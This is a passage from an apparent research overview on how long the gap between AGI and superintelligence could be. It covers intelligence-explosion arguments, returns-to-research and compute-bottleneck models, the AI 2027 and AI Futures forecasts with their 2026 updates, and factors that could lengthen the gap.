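| AI greatly speeds up AI research | earlier | probably shorter |
| robots assemble furniture reliably | earlier, if AGI requires a body | none |
| governments limit the computing power used for training | later, if the limit comes before AGI | longer, if it is still in force afterwards |

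Evidence about the gap between AGI and superintelligence is harder to find than evidence about when AGI will arrive. In December 2025, Kokotajlo named several things that would change his forecast for AGI's date. For example, AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would be a reason to expect AGI sooner, and growth of twofold or less a reason to expect it later. He expected little evidence about the speed of takeoff within a year, and thought disputes about how to model it mattered more.

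On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The biggest reason was a METR estimate of how much AI progress at Anthropic had sped up. Thompson's ASI count stayed at two despite this evidence. He follows the news closely, and *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* notes that he now updates the ASI checklist more often than the AGI countdown, but he doesn't say what the new entries imply about dates.

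Forecasters should explain why they change a forecast. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and gave the reasons, so readers could discount any piece of evidence they doubted. Sarma and colleagues advise against going further and tying automatic policy responses to such evidence. AI has already passed several thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and people disagreed at the time about what each one meant.

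Readers also need a way to judge whether to trust the forecaster. AGI will arrive only once, so nobody can build a track record by predicting it. Sarma and colleagues suggest regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. A tracker could do the same on a small scale by publishing a few such predictions in each issue and reporting how the old ones turned out. Accuracy over a year or two doesn't guarantee accuracy over ten, but large errors about the next year would give readers good reason to doubt the tracker's date for superintelligence.

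## How AI research done by AI could shorten the gap

The worked example used invented gaps of 1, 4 and 10 years. Forecasters who expect the real gap to be short nearly always say this is because AI will take over the research that improves AI.

### The argument from Good to Bostrom

In an argument published in 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

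Good's machine would already be an ASI under most current definitions. His argument therefore explains why AI might keep improving after ASI, but not why ASI would come soon after AGI. For ASI to come soon after AGI, AI has to speed up research while it is still only about as good as people.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument with premises that start at human level:

1. There will be AI as intelligent as people.
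2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, then AI that exceeds the cleverest person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse will follow soon after.

Chalmers allowed for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next system. He also used "soon" to mean within decades, so all three premises could be true even if the gap lasted thirty years.

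The third premise depends on how much each generation of AI improves on the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, and each later gain is half the previous one. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He described the speed as the effort put into improving the AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. AI increases the effort when it joins the research, but the difficulty probably increases too, as researchers use up the easy improvements. Researchers have kept this ratio in most later models and tried to estimate its values.

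### Four routes from AGI to ASI

AI doing its own research is one of the four routes to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. The routes can operate at the same time and speed each other up.

The first is scaling. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Together, these trends make "effective compute" grow roughly tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough to run more copies of an AI than there are people for every copy running today. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that billions of fast AGIs would amount to an ASI, even if each were only as clever as a person. They are less sure that the money, energy and data can keep growing for that long.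 High-quality human text, for example, may run out later this decade.

A second route is a new approach to AI, as different from today's models as those models are from earlier AI. Nobody can forecast such an invention from a trend. Researchers would probably look harder for one if scaling stopped working.

AI agents could also form a collective that is far more capable than any of its members, just as a research institute is more capable than one scientist. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee at once, so a company of AIs might need fewer layers of management. But human groups benefit from members who know different things, so copies of one model might gain less from working together.

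The last route, recursive improvement, comes in three forms. AI can write better code and design better chips for its successors. It can produce better training data, as AlphaZero did when it became superhuman at chess by learning from its own games, without any change to its design. AI agents can also specialise, which frees resources for more agents and more specialisation. Genewein and colleagues compare this to the division of labour among people, giving the example of Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to grow his own food.

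They don't say how long any of the routes would take. Past trends are a guide only for scaling, and recursive improvement has no precedent. It might also stall, for instance if AI produced new ideas faster than anyone could tell which were improvements. But it is the route most likely to make the gap much shorter than existing trends suggest, so most attempts to model the gap focus on it.

### A basic model

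The usual model comes from the economics of innovation. Let *S* be the effectiveness of AI software, meaning how much useful work a company gets out of a fixed number of chips, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. The percentage growth rate of *S* is

growth rate of *S* = *k* · *R*^*λ* · *S*^(−*β*)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes crowding. Twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate, and *λ* is then below 1. The exponent *β* describes how much harder it gets to find improvements as the software gets better.

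With a fixed staff of human researchers, growth slows as *S* rises. To keep growth steady, the company must hire fast enough for *R*^*λ* to grow as fast as *S*^*β*. Software then doubles *λ*/*β* times for each doubling of research effort. This ratio is the returns to research, *r*.

The situation changes if AI does the research. When software becomes twice as effective, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *S*. Putting that into the formula gives

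growth rate of *S* = constant · *S*^(*λ* − *β*)

If *λ* is larger than *β*, so that *r* is above 1, growth speeds up as the software improves. If *r* is below 1, the software keeps improving but growth slows down. If *r* is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady percentage. (Ord uses the letter *r* for 1 + *λ* − *β*, so the two versions generally have different values, but both are above 1 in the same cases.)

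Each doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. Suppose *β* is 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months:

| Returns to research (*r*) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 21 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as effective. Whether *r* is slightly above or below 1 therefore makes the difference between three years and ten.

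The starting speed matters just as much. If the first doubling takes 1 month instead of 6, all these times fall to a sixth, so ten doublings take about 6 months when *r* is 1.2 and about 20 months when it is 0.8. A company with poor returns and a fast start would therefore complete ten doublings in 20 months, while one with good returns and a slow start would need 35. Whether *r* is above 1 determines whether progress keeps accelerating, though people often mistake *r* > 1 for the condition for a short gap.

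Six months is a reasonable doubling time when progress depends mostly on people. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, which is a doubling every 5 to 8 months. If the first doubling took 1 month, AI would already have made research about six times as fast when that doubling began.

With *β* at 1, the example's *r* of 1.2 requires *λ* to be 1.2, which means that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. Economists usually assume that *λ* is at most 1. If *λ* is 1 and *r* is still 1.2, ten doublings take 38 months instead of 35.

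The number of chips is also fixed in the example, but companies keep buying more. If *C* is the computing power available for research, *R* is proportional to *C* · *S*, and software growth no longer fades when *r* is below 1. It settles at *r*/(1 − *r*) times the growth rate of *C*. With *r* at 0.8, software grows four times as fast as computing power, so if computing power doubled every year, software would eventually double every three months.

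In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a related argument that doesn't depend on *r*. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will start growing at something like AI's rate. They expect this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, which could still mean a gap of several years between AGI and superintelligence.

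Finally, the model can't be used to work out how many doublings separate AGI from ASI, and ten was only an example. If there are three, the gap is short for any plausible *r*, but if there are forty, an *r* of 0.8 makes the gap extremely long unless computing power keeps growing.

### Davidson's compute-centric report

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy was an early attempt to put numbers into a model of this kind. It measures progress in effective compute:

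effective compute = software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson first estimated a distance. His best guess was that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He then estimated how long it would take to cover that distance:

| Version of the estimate | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
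|---|---|
| simple calculation with no help from AI | 8 years |
| the same, with more of the bottlenecks included | 12 years |
| AI automates part of the research | 5 years |
| median of many simulations with uncertain inputs | 3 years |

AI's help with research cut the time by more than half, and this was before AI could do all of it.

Davidson gave much less attention to what happens after AGI, but his best guess was that superintelligence would follow in under a year if people didn't deliberately slow down. He defined AGI as AI that does virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and superintelligence as AI that is very significantly better than people at virtually all of them. He reasoned that AGI would increase research effort on software more than tenfold, and that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

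Under this formula, the guess of under a year requires mild crowding, a short distance to superintelligence or much more than ten times the effort. If ten times the effort made research ten times as fast, and improvements got no harder to find, software would double ten times in a year and become about 1,000 times as effective. If crowding were severe, with *λ* at 0.5, the same effort would make research only about three times as fast. Software would then double three times and become 8 times as effective, which might not be enough to turn a professional into a superintelligence. But AGI could well provide much more than ten times the effort, since a company could run a very large number of copies.

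The report's dates now look too late, which makes the question more urgent. Its median year for AGI was 2043. According to AI Futures, computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and the same model with newer data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year. They later added that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

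In the accompanying forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain how so much could happen so quickly. They divide the takeoff into three steps between four milestones: a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher (as good as the best human researchers, but faster and more numerous), a superintelligent AI researcher (vastly better than the best) and ASI. For each step, they guess how long human researchers would need without AI's help or extra computing power. They then guess how many times faster software would improve with the AI available at the start and end of the step.

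| Step | Time for people alone | Speed-up, from start to end | Median date of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| superhuman coder → superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no time at all) | 5 → 25 times | July 2027 |
| superhuman → superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 → 250 times | November 2027 |
| superintelligent AI researcher → ASI | 95 years | 250 → 2,000 times | April 2028 |

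In the middle row, nineteen years of research would take about nine months at 25 times the normal speed and less than one month at 250 times. Because the speed-up rises during the step, the research would take between these two times, about four months. Over the three steps, AI would do well over a century of human research in 13 months.

The speed-ups are smaller than the AI's abilities might suggest. A superhuman coder works 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that coding would become about 100 times as fast but overall progress only 5 times as fast, because people would still choose the experiments and everyone would still have to wait for the results.

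Their uncertainty was far larger than the single dates suggest. Their 80% range for how long people would need to complete the last step ran from 2.4 years to a million years. Their 80% range for the arrival of ASI ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100, even assuming that the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027. The median of about a year therefore summarizes very different possibilities, including some with no intelligence explosion.

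This forecast also needed a value for *r*. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked backwards from their own guess that the first step would take four years, a method AI Futures later called crude. This gave a value above 1, with each doubling of the speed-up taking about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so all the doublings together would take about 3.3 times as long as the first (1 ÷ 0.3). Much of the case for a one-year takeoff therefore rested on a guess about what human researchers could do in four years.

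### The AI Futures Model

The model that replaced this forecast in December 2025 covers the path from today's AI to superintelligence in three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher. The third is the intelligence explosion, when AI improves AI without people. Its milestones are the superintelligent AI researcher, TED-AI (as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) and ASI.

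AI Futures predicted the first stage by extending the trend in METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, then guessing what length corresponds to an Automated Coder. The later stages depend mainly on "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Coding matters less and less in these stages because the company already has far more code than its chips can test.

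AI Futures then asked a version of the question about *r*: if AI does all the research and only its taste improves, with no new chips or better coding, does each doubling of AI's boost to research take less time than the last? Better taste shortens the doublings by getting more out of every experiment, but improvements also become harder to find, which lengthens them. With Eli Lifland's inputs, in the median case each doubling took 20% longer than the last, so taste alone didn't cause an explosion, but the doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations.

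This is much less dramatic than the AI 2027 forecast, mainly because of a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The takeoff could still be fast, since the full model includes growing computing power. It gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to ASI in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

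These figures start from an Automated Coder, which might be very bad at law or medicine, so they don't measure the gap between AGI and ASI. The milestone closest to AGI is TED-AI, which comes later, so that gap is only the last part of the takeoff. AI Futures modelled that part most roughly, because it had to estimate skill at everything else from skill at AI research.

### The 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026, mostly towards earlier dates. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They raised the figure to about 75% in July. In April, the project moved Lifland's median date for an Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030,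 and moved the medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

The August update by Lifland and colleagues introduced a simpler way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. It uses "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

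The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model, because Lifland and colleagues added the time a company needs to train a new system with a better algorithm. The earlier version had let AI benefit from the algorithm without that wait. This was a fairly basic omission, and they acknowledged that there might be others like it.

In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic that AI had sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by then had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

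They reached these dates in several ways. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations, most of which ignored further acceleration, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

In the basic model, this is evidence about the starting speed. If AI is already speeding up research before anyone has built an AGI, the first doubling after AGI should be short. It is weaker evidence about whether later doublings will get shorter still. The update is also a reason for caution about the model behind it, because a model that predicted the autumn of 2026 so badly could be just as wrong about 2028, in either direction.

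### Why the time between generations matters

When *r* is 1.2 in the basic model, the doublings keep getting shorter after the tenth, and infinitely many fit into the first 46 months, at which point software becomes infinitely effective. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The infinity is a sign that the model must stop working before then, and in his paper Ord investigates what would stop it.

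After AI finds an improvement, someone has to build it into a new system before the next round can start. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. The basic model leaves this out and treats improvement as continuous, as if AI benefited from each discovery at once. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total improvement over that period is also finite, however large each round's improvement is.

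Ord proves that two conditions are necessary and together sufficient for a true singularity. The rounds of improvement must shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them take a finite total time, and the gains must not shrink so quickly that their total stays below some limit. In a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes 2 years, the next 1 year, the next 6 months, and so on, for a total of 4 years. If the rounds instead took 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time would grow without limit and there would be no singularity, even if AI improved enormously in each round.

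Generation times probably have a minimum. In Ord's examples, a new way of making chips takes decades, a better way of training models takes months, and changes to the software around a model take seconds. The quickest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so those improvements would soon run out.

A minimum round length still allows very rapid progress. If each round makes AI 20% better, AI becomes 1.4 times as good in a year with six-month rounds, 9 times as good with one-month rounds, and about 13,000 times as good with one-week rounds. Ord thinks growth will probably accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, continue at a steady but much faster percentage rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Ord also points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year. At that speed, the gap between AGI and ASI would be two years if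 human researchers would need twenty.

Ord also shows that whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole future relationship between AI's capability and its rate of improvement, so nobody can settle the matter by measuring *r* over a few years. Monthly growth in some measure of AI could go from 10% to 20% to 30% on a curve with no singularity, though many people would take this as a sign that one was coming. An *r* above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, but *r* could drop below 1 next year.

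In most of these models, *S* measures efficiency, so the explosion is in the amount of AI labour and not in its intelligence. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". Unlimited labour would help with a great deal, but AI might still do poorly in fields where a computer can't check the answers, so an explosion in efficiency might not produce ASI. However, AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, which these models leave out, so Ord regards them as something of a lower bound.

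### Which inputs are measured

Researchers have measured how fast AI improves today much better than they have measured anything about what happens after people stop doing the research.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| computing power used to train leading models, growing about 4.5 times a year | measured, but often from informal estimates for the largest recent models |
| algorithms, improving 3 to 6 times a year | measured on a limited set of tests |
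| length of coding task that AI can complete | measured, though nobody knows what length means that coding is automated |
| how much AI speeds up research now | partly measured, partly from staff surveys and outside estimates |
| uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder | judgement |
| how quickly AI's research taste improves | judgement, based on how quickly AI overtook people at other skills |
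| years that people alone would need between milestones | judgement |
| *r* once AI does all the research | extrapolated from research done by people, or judgement |
| distance from AGI to ASI | judgement |

The inputs in the lower half of the table have the most influence on the gap. AI Futures says that only some of its inputs are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo considered the December 2025 model the best available, but he trusted it less to predict how fast takeoff would be than when it would begin.

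The guesses also differ among people who work together. In August 2026, the three forecasters at AI Futures had early access to the same research on how good AI's research taste is. For the input for how quickly taste improves, Lifland used a median of 2.3, Halstead 2.69 and Kokotajlo 3.

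## What could lengthen the gap

Researchers need chips to run experiments on, time for the experiments to finish, and a way to tell whether the results are any good. Running more copies of an AI doesn't provide any of these, so they could lengthen the gap even if AI supplies the enormous amount of research labour that the case for a short gap rests on.

### Computing power for experiments

AI research involves a lot of trial and error. Researchers train a model with some change and see whether it improves, and each experiment uses computing power. If a million AIs doing research had to share the chips that a thousand people use now, each could run only a thousandth as many experiments as each person does.

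Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula for how much a firm gets out of its inputs. A common one is

research output = (0.5 · *L*^*ρ* + 0.5 · *K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where *L* is research labour and *K* is the computing power available for experiments. Both start at 1, so output starts at 1 too. The parameter *ρ* (rho) measures how well each input can replace the other. If *ρ* is 1, output is just the average of *L* and *K*, and plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. If *ρ* is negative, research needs both.

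With *K* fixed at 1 and *ρ* at −1, the labour term is 0.5/*L*. As *L* grows without limit, this term shrinks towards zero and output approaches 0.5^(−1), or 2, so research can never go more than twice as fast, however many researchers there are. With *ρ* at −0.25, the limit is 0.5^(−4), or 16. For any negative *ρ*, the limit is 2^(−1/*ρ*).

| *ρ* | Output with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Upper limit |
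|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.25 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

(The formula doesn't work at exactly zero, where economists use the square root of *L* · *K* instead.)

Whether *ρ* is −1 or 0 hardly matters with ten times the labour, but it makes a 500-fold difference with a million times the labour. This is because *ρ* determines how much extra labour helps once labour is plentiful and chips are scarce. AGI would make labour far more plentiful, relative to chips, than it has ever been, so past data provide little evidence about *ρ*.

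Suppose people would need 100 years to get from AGI to ASI with the chips they have at the start. AI would then need at least 50 years if *ρ* is −1, about six years if it is −0.25, and five weeks if it is −0.1. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast of a one-year takeoff assumed that AI would eventually speed up software progress 2,000 times. By this formula, a speedup that large is possible with fixed chips only if *ρ* is above about −0.09.

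The number of chips won't stay fixed, though, and the limit rises in proportion to *K*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. If computing power for research grew that fast throughout, with unlimited labour, the 50 years would shrink to about 3.4 years and the six years to about 1.8. A compute bottleneck therefore makes the gap very long only if the growth in chips also slows, which may happen because companies could run short of electricity or money.

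### Attempts to estimate the bottleneck

Researchers have tried to find *ρ* for AI research, and their answers range from no bottleneck at all to a complete one.

One approach is to borrow figures from the rest of the economy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, reports that economists' estimates for labour and physical capital run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to between about 2 and 100 times. Researchers at Epoch AI had used a figure for US manufacturing, about −0.4, to argue that an explosion based on software alone would soon end. That figure would limit the speed-up to about 6 times.

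Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. Economists measured them in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The figures also reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms gradually find ways to use whatever they have most of. Reorganising a factory takes years, but Davidson thinks fast AIs might reorganise their own research in days or weeks.

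He also thinks a limit of 10 is implausibly low, given how much a company could gain by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping failures early. He guesses that *ρ* is between −0.2 and 0, which puts the limit at 32 or higher. His estimate is mostly judgement, and he accepts that a sceptic could reasonably argue for a low limit.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) instead used data from AI companies. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily a company can replace people with computing power, the more it should respond by increasing its computing power per employee. The size of the response gives the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), which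 is above 1 when *ρ* is positive and below 1 when *ρ* is negative.

Their estimate was 2.58, which means labour can replace computing power and research speed has no limit. They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, assuming that companies with bigger models need bigger experiments. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimate became −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, the limit on research speed is 1, so extra labour wouldn't help.

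The data are too poor to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research computing over time, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. The exact fraction doesn't affect the results, but keeping it constant does, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption. They warn that this could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is also shaky. It fell below 1, to 0.89, when they calculated the price of computing power differently, though that is within the margin of error.

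Scarce chips can prevent an explosion even without an upper limit. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers the case where *ρ* is 0, but gives computing power a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, because that is about its estimated share of research spending. Eight times the labour then only doubles research output. This cuts the returns to research, *r*, to a third of what they would be if labour were the only input, and all of the paper's estimates of *r* fall below 1. Software progress would then slow unless companies kept adding chips.

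Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on substitution inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

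The most important reply to the compute objection is that researchers need experiments rather than chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a model of a given ability with half the computing power, so it can run twice as many experiments of that kind. More generally, if software improves by a factor of *S*, the same chips can run *S* times as many AI researchers and *S* times as many experiments. Both inputs in the formula are then multiplied by *S*, so output is too, whatever *ρ* is, and the limit disappears.

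This doesn't work if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a crux of the debate is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says many don't.

Forethought's note also responds to the objection that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck on progress in algorithms. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it apparently hasn't.

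But progress may have kept up only because training runs were growing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) explains that some improvements are worth much more at large scale. In one set of experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. Someone measuring software progress year by year would count this growing advantage as new improvements, even though companies were only using the same invention in bigger runs. That kind of progress would stop if the number of chips were fixed.

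The figure of 20,000 comes from extending the trend by about five orders of magnitude, so it is very uncertain. Ho also thinks better training data explain much of the recent progress, and AI might be able to improve data without larger training runs. Still, the article weakens Davidson's argument, because the last ten years don't show what happens when researchers get better and training runs stop growing.

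Davidson's and Ho's estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software could improve 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware, and Ho gives roughly a 15% chance of software progress on that scale. ASI might need a much smaller improvement, so neither figure is the probability of a short gap.

### The time that training takes

Some delays would remain even with unlimited chips, because each round of improvement takes time, as Ord argues. Ho and Whitfill add that some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The production function leaves these delays out.

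Suppose a new generation of AI takes nine months of research followed by three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, a generation takes 3.9 months instead of 12, so progress is only about three times as fast. Even if the research took no time, training would limit progress to four generations a year. At that rate, reaching ASI would take one year if it were four generations away and five years if it were twenty.

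Companies could shorten training as their software improved. If it became ten times as efficient, they could train a model of the same ability in nine days instead of three months. A company would often prefer to train a better model for three months, but it could choose shorter runs if waiting became the main obstacle. Some improvements don't require a new training run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several that developers can add to a model they have already trained, such as better prompts, access to tools, and ways of generating many answers and selecting the best. Training time therefore seems more likely to add months or a few years to the gap than decades.

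### Ideas that get harder to find

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy improvements that AI researchers have already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

AI can overcome this if the returns to research are above 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from past progress that it could. Most of the estimates Tadepalli collected are above 1, but the lowest is 0.83, and most of the ranges around the estimates include values below 1.

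Tadepalli's own model also requires AI to take over more kinds of research task, because otherwise the tasks that only people can do will hold up the rest. AI must still become more efficient, since the same chips would have to cover more tasks. On Tadepalli's figures, AI is taking over tasks quickly enough. Each time the length of task it can complete doubles, it automates about 60% of the work still left to people. It is doubtful whether efficiency will improve quickly enough, with estimated returns of 1.07.

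Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and including it would presumably lower the figure.

Some improvements are also limited in size. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on AI chips. If that code already achieves 50% of the maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. The parts of a system that AI can't improve may also limit progress, much as the steps left to people limit a partly automated project. For reasons like these, they expect "growth spurts", in which AI research accelerates for a while and then slows down.

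In *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, each new model quickly finds the improvements within its reach, and then progress slows until a better model arrives. *Expenditure on Agents (2026)* argues that today's AI agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, so spending more on the same agent soon stops helping. If this is also true of the first AGIs, a million copies of one might contribute much less to research than a million varied human researchers would. The slowdowns needn't be long, however, if the improvements each model finds help to produce the next one.

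Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles of this kind to eventually turn explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows when. The slowdown can lengthen the gap only if it starts before AI reaches ASI.

### Slow experiments and slow checks

Experiments in AI research run on computers, but experiments in drug development and particle physics can take years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up such fields less than mathematics or computer science.

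Slow experiments would delay discoveries, but they wouldn't necessarily delay ASI. Most definitions of ASI compare AI with people, who also have to wait for experiments such as clinical trials. An AI that designed better trials than any human expert would already be ahead of the experts, even if each trial took five years. Slow experiments would delay ASI if AI had to learn from their results before it could surpass people. It's an open question how much AI could learn from old records and simulations instead.

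The same problem arises with work that nobody can check quickly, such as a business strategy or a way of teaching children to read, because the feedback may take years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues show how an intelligence explosion could happen without quickly leading to ASI. They divide AI's abilities into narrow ones, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so AI could get better and better at making itself efficient while improving only slowly at management or law.

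Progress in narrow abilities might spread to the broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, discovers how to learn from very few examples and to keep learning while in use, which would make slow feedback matter much less. Without a discovery like that, slow feedback is probably the best reason to expect a gap of many years even if AI research becomes extremely fast, because more chips and researchers don't make the results of a business strategy arrive sooner.

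### Deliberate delay

Companies could also decide not to build the next system, or governments could forbid them to. A two-year ban on large training runs between AGI and ASI would lengthen the gap by up to two years. The delay might be shorter if companies kept improving their algorithms during the ban and used the improvements when it ended.

Some opposition to AI already affects the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local resistance in the first three months of 2026. How much such cancellations slow research again depends on *ρ*. If AI labour is plentiful, halving the computing power available for experiments halves the speed of research when *ρ* is −1, slows it by 29% when *ρ* is 0, and hardly slows it at all when *ρ* is 0.5. So people who believe in a strong compute bottleneck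 should also expect limits on chips to be an effective way of delaying superintelligence.

Voluntary delay is harder to sustain because a company that pauses alone risks losing its lead. It therefore has a reason to pause only if its rivals do. Restrictions on releasing models may not delay ASI much, since a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research.

### Slow effects and slow progress

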